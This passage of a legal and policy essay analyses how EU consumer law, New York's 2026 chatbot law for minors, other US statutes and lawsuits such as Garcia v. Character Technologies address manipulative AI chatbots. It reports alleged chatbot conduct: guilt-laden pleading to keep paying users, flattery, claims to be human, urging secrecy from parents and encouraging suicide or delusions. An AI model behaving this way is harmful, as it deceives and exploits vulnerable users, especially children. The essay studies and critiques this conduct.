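The woman in the companion example has a better case under consumer law than under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Her decisions to pay and to keep her subscription are transactional decisions, and the chatbot's months of pleading could amount to undue influence. The authority would have to show that the pleading was likely to affect an average consumer, or convince a court to consider her individually, but it would not have to prove that the chatbot caused her depression. The company would again argue that needy messages have little effect on most users. The company's records of whether users paid more after the chatbot pleaded with them would be better evidence for either side.

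She might also get her money back. Since 2022, the existing directive has required member states to let consumers harmed by unfair practices claim compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Recovering the 1,200 euros would be easier than recovering damages for her illness, because she would have to prove what caused the illness.

The Digital Fairness Act would help her most if an authority treated the pleading as a repeated attempt to make her reverse a decision, a dark pattern on the proposed blacklist. Otherwise she would have the general ban on manipulative interfaces and perhaps an off switch. The proposal would also require a button for ending online subscriptions, so she could stop paying without telling the character. She is an adult, so the KIDS Act's rule on emotional dependency would not be aimed at her, but a provider that could not keep minors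 out of its app would have to change the chatbot for everyone.

In the US, her lost money and her illness could count as substantial injury. The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that she could not reasonably have avoided them, which would be difficult because the pleading was open and she could have closed the app. Evidence that the company knew some users were unable to stop would strengthen the Commission's case.

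The assistant in the opinion example is itself a product, and people choose it partly because they expect balanced answers. Consumer law can therefore apply even though the assistant is not advertising a product and no one buys anything because of the slant. If the provider advertises the assistant as neutral, that claim is misleading under EU law and probably deceptive under American law. If the provider says nothing either way, an EU authority could argue that it has left out information consumers need to decide whether to use the assistant.

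Such a case would concern what the provider told its customers about the assistant, so the authority would not need to measure the three-point shift or decide which side of the tax question is right. It would have to show that the slant was likely to matter to an average consumer's choice of assistant. The provider could comply by disclosing the slant while continuing to promote its view of the tax.

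## New York's limits on how chatbots may relate to minors

Consumer law can apply to a chatbot's pleading only when the pleading affects a decision someone makes as a customer. A new law in New York prohibits the pleading itself when the user may be a child. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The State Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

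### Which chatbots the law covers

The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to "covered AI companions". The name is misleading because the definition includes any generative AI system that people can write or talk to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A company does not have to market the system as a friend, so general assistants such as ChatGPT appear to be covered, although no court or regulator has yet confirmed this. The Raine family's lawsuit, which concerns a general assistant, helps explain why the definition is so broad.

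California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, has a narrower definition. It covers only systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect even that definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

New York exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for one of three purposes: customer service; efficiency, research or technical help; or a business's internal use. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot cannot answer questions about anything else, so a coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up is not exempt. A tutor might count as research or technical help if it is restricted to algebra, but not if it answers questions on any subject.

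### The twelve restricted features

The law restricts design features that do any of the following at any point in a conversation. The illustrations are invented and are not part of the statute.

| Restricted feature | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was sad while you were gone" |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "As your tutor, I expect better" |
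| Framing answers as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals | "I think the second poem is better" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Asking about loneliness during a maths exercise |
| Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before | Bringing up last week's argument with a parent |
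| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature | Hinting that it is secretly conscious |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors | Whatever the attorney general lists in regulations |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or substance abuse | Tips for hiding an eating disorder |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from professionals or suitable adults | "Don't tell your parents about our chats" |
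| Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Continuing a story instead of showing a crisis line |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Explicit stories or images |

Hardly anyone defends the last four when the user is a child. The others are more controversial because they include things that make chatbots pleasant to use.

The rule on emotions also covers fictional characters and makes no exception for role-play. A chatbot that plays Cleopatra in a history lesson suggests that it is a human character, so the lesson could break the rule even if every pupil knows the chatbot is playing a role.

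The rule on opinions depends on how the chatbot phrases its answer. If a child asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot is not allowed to reply "I think the second one", but it can apparently say that the second has stronger imagery. This may stop children from treating the chatbot as a person with tastes of its own, but it does little to reduce the influence of the judgement.

At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But the statute restricts using such information, not storing it. It also doesn't define a session, so a child who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later may have started a new one.

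*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that shows a drawback of this rule. A child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. It might also prevent a chatbot from answering more carefully because the child mentioned suicide the day before. A chatbot can use what a child confides either to manipulate or to protect the child, and the rule does not distinguish between these uses.

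### Praise for a pupil's essay

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. An earlier draft referred only to flattery that took priority over the user's safety, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The final version omits that condition, which praise for homework would seldom have met.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old shows a chatbot her essay on the causes of the First World War. If the chatbot says her second paragraph is convincing because it dates each country's mobilisation, she can check that reason, and few people would call the praise flattery. Telling her "You're a brilliant historian" after reading a page of clichés is plainly flattery. "Great start, keep going!" is harder to classify, because teachers say it to almost everyone and it often helps.

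Flattery ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise. Sincerity is little use as a test for a chatbot, so a regulator would have to ask whether the user's work deserved the praise. Investigators could, for example, submit good and bad essays and compare the replies. If the chatbot calls them all excellent, it is flattering its users. This method is better at detecting a pattern of flattery than at deciding whether a single sentence is excessive.

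A California State Assembly committee analysis of a chatbot bill instead defines "sycophantic" as having the primary purpose of validating what a user prefers or wants. Purpose is harder to prove than a pattern of undeserved praise, but a purpose test would be less likely to restrict a cheerful tutoring chatbot.

New York's other restrictions settle some cases that the word "flattery" leaves open. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or flattery. It is probably unlawful either way, because the chatbot is claiming a human emotion. "I loved your ending" is probably unlawful for the same reason. A cautious company will train its chatbot to comment on a pupil's essay without talking about itself. This is also decent advice for giving feedback, although a discouraged pupil may need more warmth than it allows.

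### Age checks for everyone, or the child's version for everyone

A company may offer the restricted features to a user in New York only if it does not actually know that the user is under 18 and has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. A company that never checks ages fails the second condition for every user, even if it does not know that any particular user is a child. It can avoid age checks by removing the restricted features for everyone in the state.

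The attorney general can issue regulations on age checks. Until they are in force, the statute sets the requirements. A company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It may use the information it collects only for the age check, and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires keeping it.

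The method has to guard "reasonably" against circumvention, so it does not have to be infallible. A company that uses a proper method, and has no other knowledge of the user's age, does not violate the law if a fifteen-year-old gets past the check.

### Who can enforce it

Only the attorney general can bring a case under the statute. The court can order a company to stop the violation, return money obtained through it, give up its profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it. It can also impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The statute does not define whether a violation is one message, one conversation or one child, which could greatly change the total penalty.

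Injured users have no right to sue under the statute. An early version would have let them seek punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Users can complain through a website that the attorney general must set up. A company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability.

### Proof without a changed mind

To prove most violations, the attorney general needs a record of what the chatbot wrote and evidence of whether the company checked the user's age. The attorney general does not have to show that the child believed the chatbot, changed her mind or became dependent on it, or that anyone intended these effects. In this respect New York's list resembles the blacklist in European consumer law more than the EU's ban on manipulation.

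The New York law also gives easily fooled people more protection from deception than the EU's average-consumer standard does. Under the New York law, an output is deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency" to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors".

The drawback is that companies may be liable for harmless or accidental behaviour. Because language models produce varied text, no developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never say it is happy to help. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make a company liable. A company would argue that an accidental output is not a "design feature", but the attorney general could reply that the definition includes features that produce such outputs "at any point". A sensible prosecutor would look for a pattern of such outputs, but companies can't rely on prosecutors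 to do so.

A list of features can also omit effective ones. The "one more thing" message, the most effective in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, need not express an emotion or imply a relationship. New York's rule on engagement does not clearly apply either, because it concerns outputs that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can add by regulation only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The message might count as deceptive if the chatbot had nothing more to tell.

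### Disclosure in New York and California, intent in Texas

New York's earlier law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and remains in force. It requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general enforces it (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). The law protects adults as well as children, but it does not stop a chatbot from expressing affection between reminders. It defines a companion partly by its asking unsolicited emotional questions, which the new law restricts for minors.

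California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, also combines disclosure with procedures for suicide and self-harm. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must give break reminders and take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The fixed sum makes a lawsuit possible when the harm is hard to value in money. But the user still has to show an injury and a breach of one of these duties, and making a user feel guilty is not in itself a breach.

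In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. From July 2027, companies that let children use their chatbots must assess risks before release, publish a child safety policy, submit to independent audits and switch off long-term memory by default. Companies that do not determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone. Brinsa notes that California generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so a company can defend itself by showing how it tested and corrected its product. New York offers no comparable defence, which makes it harder for a company to excuse a bad product with good paperwork, although California's approach suits a technology that nobody fully controls.

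The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of inciting or encouraging people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies normally have 60 days to correct a violation before they can be sued.

This intent test protects companies from liability for accidents, but it excludes most of the manipulation that chatbots learn from training data and user ratings. A company whose chatbot encouraged a suicide could argue that it only wanted longer conversations. Knowing about a harm is different from intending it, though evidence that managers knew about such replies and let them continue might help prove intent.

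### Enforcement so far

New York's new law is not yet in force, so no one has tested its list in court. The most prominent state cases against chatbot companies have relied on older law. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Kentucky's attorney general reportedly brought the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company (JD Supra, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*).

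Consumer protection law lets states act against products already on the market without waiting for a new statute. But prosecutors must show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. These lawsuits also will not reveal whether a court can distinguish flattery from encouragement.

### Congress and attempts to override the states

State legislators introduced chatbot bills in 2026 partly because Congress had not acted. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists such bills in 37 states. The best-known federal proposal on chatbots and minors is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. Congress had not enacted comparable protections when Hochul signed New York's law.

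Technology companies and the White House prefer one national standard to dozens of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override state laws that conflict with federal policy, with an exception for child safety protections.

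Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it alone. If Congress adopted the order's exception, New York's restrictions for minors would have a good chance of surviving. New York's 2025 AI companion law would be at greater risk of being overridden because it protects users of every age.

### The case for the law and the objections

Supporters argue that simulated friendship is itself dangerous for children. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users neglect them, which makes the users feel guilty enough to keep chatting. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. These figures indicate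 how many children the law could affect, but they don't measure how many have been harmed by chatbots.

Another survey, by the research organisation RAND, found that 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Supporters of the law can argue from this that companies should not experiment on so many unhappy young people, while opponents can argue that some of them will lose the only support they are willing to ask for. The law allows a chatbot to respond directly when a child mentions a feeling, but not to follow up the next day.

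The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a related objection before New York introduced this bill. Its *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) argues that many state bills focus only on the risks of companions, although both adults and children can benefit from them. New York's law leaves companions available to adults who pass an age check. For minors, it removes most of what makes a chatbot a companion, regardless of any benefits.

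In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo on an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council predicted that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, and that poorer pupils would lose most because they use AI in place of private tutors. This prediction depends on companies choosing to exclude children rather than build a plainer AI tutor for them. A large company can probably afford to build one, but a small one facing $25,000 penalties may exclude children in New York to avoid the risk.

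Civil liberties groups object most strongly to age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the GUARD Act because it would make every chatbot user, including adults, prove their age. New York's rules on deletion and anonymity reduce the privacy risk, but adults still have to trust that a company or its contractor has deleted a face scan. Someone who wants to ask about an illness or an abusive partner may not want to take that risk. Under New York's law, they can still ask a chatbot that has no restricted features without an age check.

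The complaint about vagueness is the most persuasive and the easiest to fix. Regulations could define flattery, exempt obvious role-play and allow chatbots to use earlier health information for a safety warning. The statute authorised the attorney general to start writing rules immediately, but Bot Mutiny found none by the end of October. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, also says the vague wording raises First Amendment concerns.

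### The companion example, at two ages

Suppose the woman in the companion example lives in New York. If the company has confirmed by a permitted method that she is an adult, the new law does not restrict the chatbot's pleading. The 2025 law entitles her to regular reminders that she is talking to AI, which she already knows. The chatbot would have to refer her to a crisis service if she expressed suicidal thoughts, but not have to do anything if she withdrew from her friends.

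If the company never checked her age, the pleading is unlawful even though she is an adult. The attorney general could demand that the company return the money it obtained through the violation, perhaps including her 1,200 euros, without having to prove what caused her depression. The law would protect her only because the company had not checked her age, so she would lose that protection as soon as it introduced a proper age check.

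Suppose she is 15, and the company knows it or has not checked. The guilt appeals clearly violate the rule on emotional appeals, and a claim that the chatbot will be lonely also violates the rule on human emotions. Transcripts would be enough to prove both violations. If each pleading message counts as a violation, one message a day for four months could bring penalties of about $3 million for one user, roughly a hundred times the highest fine under China's companion rules. To recover damages for her depression, the attorney general would still have to prove that the violations caused it.

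The case is harder if she got past a proper age check, because the law then protects her only if the company has actual knowledge that she is a minor. She might have told the chatbot about her ninth-grade homework, but the statute does not specify whether telling only the chatbot counts as giving the company actual knowledge. If it does not count, a company could avoid liability by never looking at its chatbot's conversations.

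### The opinion example

The slanted assistant is probably a covered system, but the law would restrict only one way of presenting the slant. If the assistant says "I think this tax is unfair" to anyone whose age the provider has not checked, it violates the rule on personal opinions. If it gives the same users a one-sided selection of true facts and never says "I", none of the listed features clearly applies. The one-sided selection is worse on Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, because users can recognise an opinion more easily than slant in a selection of facts.

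The attorney general could try to fill this gap with a regulation that treats undisclosed political tuning as deceptive to minors. The provider could still use the slant on verified adults, who probably make up most of the million users. The provider would also have a strong incentive to challenge the regulation under the First Amendment, because it would restrict true statements about a political question.

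## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the free speech defence

New York's law gives injured users no right to sue, so a family seeking compensation must rely on older rules about defective products, negligence and deception. The company can answer that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes as free speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, produced the first ruling on that defence in a case about a companion chatbot.

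### What the lawsuit claimed

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February, aged 14. According to her complaint, he had spent ten months talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion app then rated for ages 12 and up. He felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters, spent more time alone and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

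Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on similar technology. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway decided which claims could go ahead. At this stage a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Her order, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), therefore does not establish that the app caused the boy's death. It let all the main claims proceed except one:

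| Claim | What Garcia had to allege | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A defective product caused the death | Proceeds, if the defect is in the app and not in the ideas it expressed |
| Failure to warn | A missing warning caused the death | Proceeds, because she said that a warning would have led her to stop him using the app |
| Negligence | The companies created a foreseeable risk that they could control | Proceeds |
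| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity online | The chatbot's messages to a child fell under that law | Proceeds, because neither side had argued the point in detail |
| Deceptive practices | Deception misled her son and caused actual damage | Proceeds, because many characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | It would be unfair for the companies to keep his fees and data | Proceeds |
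| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct was aimed at her or took place in her presence | Dismissed |

The alleged design defects included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems, and human mannerisms such as stuttering. The characters' remarks about sex and suicide, by contrast, were ideas or expressions. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts had already used this reasoning in lawsuits over social media addiction.

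The judge dismissed the claim that sounds most like manipulation, noting that in Florida, outrageous conduct typically requires offensive physical contact, which a chatbot cannot commit.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the entire lawsuit, relying on their users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert this right for its users, much as the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against its young male customers.

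The defendants still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. They compared it with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but Judge Conway found that they had not explained what made it similar. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas. Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. At such an early stage of the case, Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

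Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the court's ruling a "punt". The free speech group FIRE calls the court's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the internet law scholar Goldman objects that stringing words together is the very definition of speech. He says the court could have asked who was speaking, but not whether anyone was. He adds that Justice Barrett was musing about a hypothetical case in an opinion that does not bind other courts.

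Goldman is probably right that the output is speech. People can learn from a chatbot's account of Stoicism whether or not a person chose each word. If chatbots' answers had no protection, a government could censor a large part of what people now read. But fraud and threats also consist of words, so calling the output speech would not have settled the case. Judge Conway would still have had to decide how far the First Amendment protects a product offered to children.

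### A settlement and dozens of new lawsuits

No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's order. In January 2026 the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. Other judges may find Judge Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

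Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankrupt company may be unable to pay damages, so it matters whether victims can also sue the firms behind it. Judge Conway had let Garcia pursue claims that Google was a component manufacturer, because it allegedly helped build the model, and that it aided Character Technologies by supplying customised computing services. Goldman warns that this reasoning could make model developers liable for whatever other companies build. But if developers were never liable, a small company could sell a dangerous app, go bankrupt and leave its victims unable to collect damages.

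Most of the new lawsuits are against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son, who died at 16, had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. *Raine* is still pending, and none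 of the 33 appears to have produced a verdict.

AI companies have also failed to end some other cases early, though such rulings only allow a case to continue and do not decide who is right. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In July 2026, Google failed to end a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

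The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 repeat many of the accusations that states made against Meta, which settled in August. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and long identical passages but filed separately. Courts may therefore answer the same questions differently.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A product liability claim over a chatbot requires that the chatbot count as a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have usually seen software that way. In similar litigation against social media companies, a California state court decided that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. If Judge Schulman took the same view, the families could still sue, but they would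 have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

Negligence also requires a duty of care. People in Florida normally have no duty to prevent someone's suicide unless they have taken that person into their custody. But Judge Conway found that the companies had a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. That argument is harder to make when the user harms a stranger. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

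Next, the plaintiff has to identify a defect. Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Unlike with a ladder, people have no settled expectations of a program that corrects essays, explains philosophy and responds to their troubles.

A newer case shows how hard this can be. Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into dark philosophical conversations after the boy mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Libraries also hold gloomy Stoic writing, and nobody considers them defective for it. The family's argument is stronger where the alleged flaw does not depend on the philosophy, such as the claim that ChatGPT continued the conversation after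 the boy had expressed suicidal thoughts.

A defect is easier to show in a companion app because the app has a narrower purpose and can be compared with safer products, such as the wellness app Flourish.

Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. The plaintiff has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect, although the defect need not be the only cause. This can be difficult because people who confide in chatbots are often already unhappy. Setzer's therapist, for example, had blamed social media. In another suit, reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. His illness gives OpenAI another explanation for the harm, but it may also be the reason he needed better safeguards.

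Chat logs help both plaintiffs and defendants. They record months of conversation in the user's own words, which is more evidence than courts have about most suicides. They may show someone growing more hopeless as a chatbot agrees with them, or repeatedly ignoring its advice to get help, but they can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot.

Finally, the law must recognise the harm. Death and physical injury qualify, but Cheong and colleagues found in 2024 that someone whose only injury is depression has few options. Cheong also doubts that lawsuits will make companies protect users' free will. In *Balancing Free Speech & Safety*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, she predicts that companies will say they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the particular case.

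### Section 230 and text that a model wrote

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But the statute also counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When a companion chatbot sends a message pleading with a user to stay, the words come from a model that the company trained or chose, not from another person.

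A company could reply that its model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to the user's own prompts. This argument is most convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Character.AI's custom characters are a harder case because users write their names and descriptions, but Garcia alleged that these characters depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

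At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text. Remarks at a hearing have no legal force, and the Court has not ruled on the question. The *Garcia* order does not resolve it either, because immunity was not among the defendants' main arguments.

Relying on Section 230 also makes it awkward for the company to claim that the chatbot's words express its own views, because to claim immunity it has to argue in the same filing that they came from someone else. Arguing from the listener's rights avoids this problem. Goldman suspects that this is one reason the *Garcia* defendants chose that argument, though he thinks it made them give up some of their best points about their own rights.

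### The case for protecting persuasive chatbots

People have a right to read and hear things that a government considers bad for them. If a court forces a companion app to change its characters, every user, including the many who have come to no harm, loses conversations they chose. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains that the court order Garcia requested would have fundamentally altered Character.AI's chatbot.

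A private lawsuit can also restrict speech, because a court, which is part of the state, orders the company to pay. The state action doctrine therefore favours the company, which can claim that a damages award violates its freedom of speech, while the user can't claim that a private company has violated her freedom of thought.

For decades, grieving families have blamed books, films and games, and courts have usually dismissed their claims. In a Kentucky case, a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character.AI's argument that Garcia's suit was just like these earlier ones. The fact that chatbots are unusually compelling does not rebut this argument. In a case Goldman discusses about the gaming platform Roblox, an Illinois court wrote that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply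 because expression is impactful".

A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally survive strict scrutiny, which means the government has to show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had offered psychological studies, but the Court found that they showed only a correlation and that the effects were small.

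A state defending a ban on chatbot manipulation would have better evidence than California had, because researchers have run experiments that randomly assigned people to chatbots. But those experiments did not measure depression or suicide, so a judge could fairly ask how they prove a danger of either.

The argument about political power is the most important. Whoever enforces a ban on manipulation has to decide what counts as manipulative, and officials may include dissent. China's rules for AI companions already restrict both manipulation and dissent. Cheong gives an American example, in which a state makes chatbots withhold information about abortion clinics or discourage users from seeking abortions.

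She also imagines that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE becomes popular in the United States and subtly persuades Americans to support "Chinese unity beliefs". If Congress tried to stop it, Baidu could cite a 2014 ruling by a federal court in New York that its search engine had a First Amendment right to leave out material about China's democracy movement. The First Amendment, which protects Americans from censorship by their own government, would then also protect a company that censors for another government.

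### Replies to the free speech argument

One reply is that the law can regulate how a company designs its product without regulating ideas. Goldman calls the distinction "illusory" because design is part of a developer's expression, and because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is weaker when the defect can be described without mentioning what the chatbot said, as with a missing age check or a service that keeps sending messages after a user has asked it to stop. It is stronger when a chatbot uses guilt, because the guilt is in the content of its messages.

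Another reply is that the First Amendment already allows limits on deceptive advertising. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test, the government may ban misleading commercial speech. It may also restrict truthful commercial speech if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Cheong wants a similarly flexible approach to AI, with the level of protection depending on the kind of speech, the platform's willingness to serve the public, the concentration of the industry, and the purpose and methods of the regulation. Commercial speech plainly includes a companion chatbot's messages urging its user to buy an upgrade, but a message saying it will miss her is harder to classify, even though the company may profit from it.

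Cheong's larger proposal is a "human-centered First Amendment". As CITP explains, she observes that the Supreme Court has usually protected schools, libraries, advertisers and the media for the benefit of the people they serve. She would give AI companies free speech rights on the same basis, but allow the law to stop them from distorting the thinking of the listeners those rights are supposed to help. She relies on *Island Trees School District v. Pico*, a 1982 case about pupils' access to books in a school library, and on decisions that protect a "captive audience" from speech it cannot escape. She suggests that the public may already be such an audience, because about seven companies dominate AI.

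This is a good account of why free speech matters, but it would be hard to win a case with it. *Pico* was about a school board, which is part of the government, and no opinion on the constitutional question had a majority. Users can also close an app or choose another one, so few judges would call them captive. Someone would still have to decide which messages distort people's thinking, which brings back the problem of officials calling dissent manipulative.

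An older case offers a narrower basis for regulation. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them advertisements they found sexually provocative. The householder, not an official, decided which advertisements were provocative, and the company had no right to force its mail on an unwilling recipient. A law that makes a chatbot stop when its user says goodbye could work the same way. It would protect the listener's choice without requiring the government to judge whether the chatbot's appeals were manipulative.

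### Minors and challenges to chatbot laws

Supporters of state chatbot laws also argue that children need more protection than adults. *Brown* limits this argument because the Court held that children have free speech rights too. More recent decisions have helped the states. In 2025 Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibits compulsory age checks online, unless courts ruled otherwise. A month after the *Garcia* order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages. Sexual material is a special case because states may keep it from children, so the ruling does not settle whether New York can require age checks for a chatbot that flatters its users.

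As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to a chatbot statute. In the closest recent decision, in August 2026, a federal judge again refused to block a California law that bars companies from showing children algorithmic social media feeds without parental consent. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports the judge's view that predictive algorithms that show "interesting" content are not protected speech. That reasoning is easier to apply to the order of videos in a feed than to a chatbot's sentences.

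If companies challenge New York's new law, courts may uphold some parts and not others. Strong precedents support the prohibition on sexually explicit conduct. The rules against personal opinions and flattery are more vulnerable, because they depend on what the chatbot says and don't define flattery.

### Liability in the European Union

European courts also protect freedom of expression, but they generally allow restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The main question in the EU is therefore what a victim can prove.

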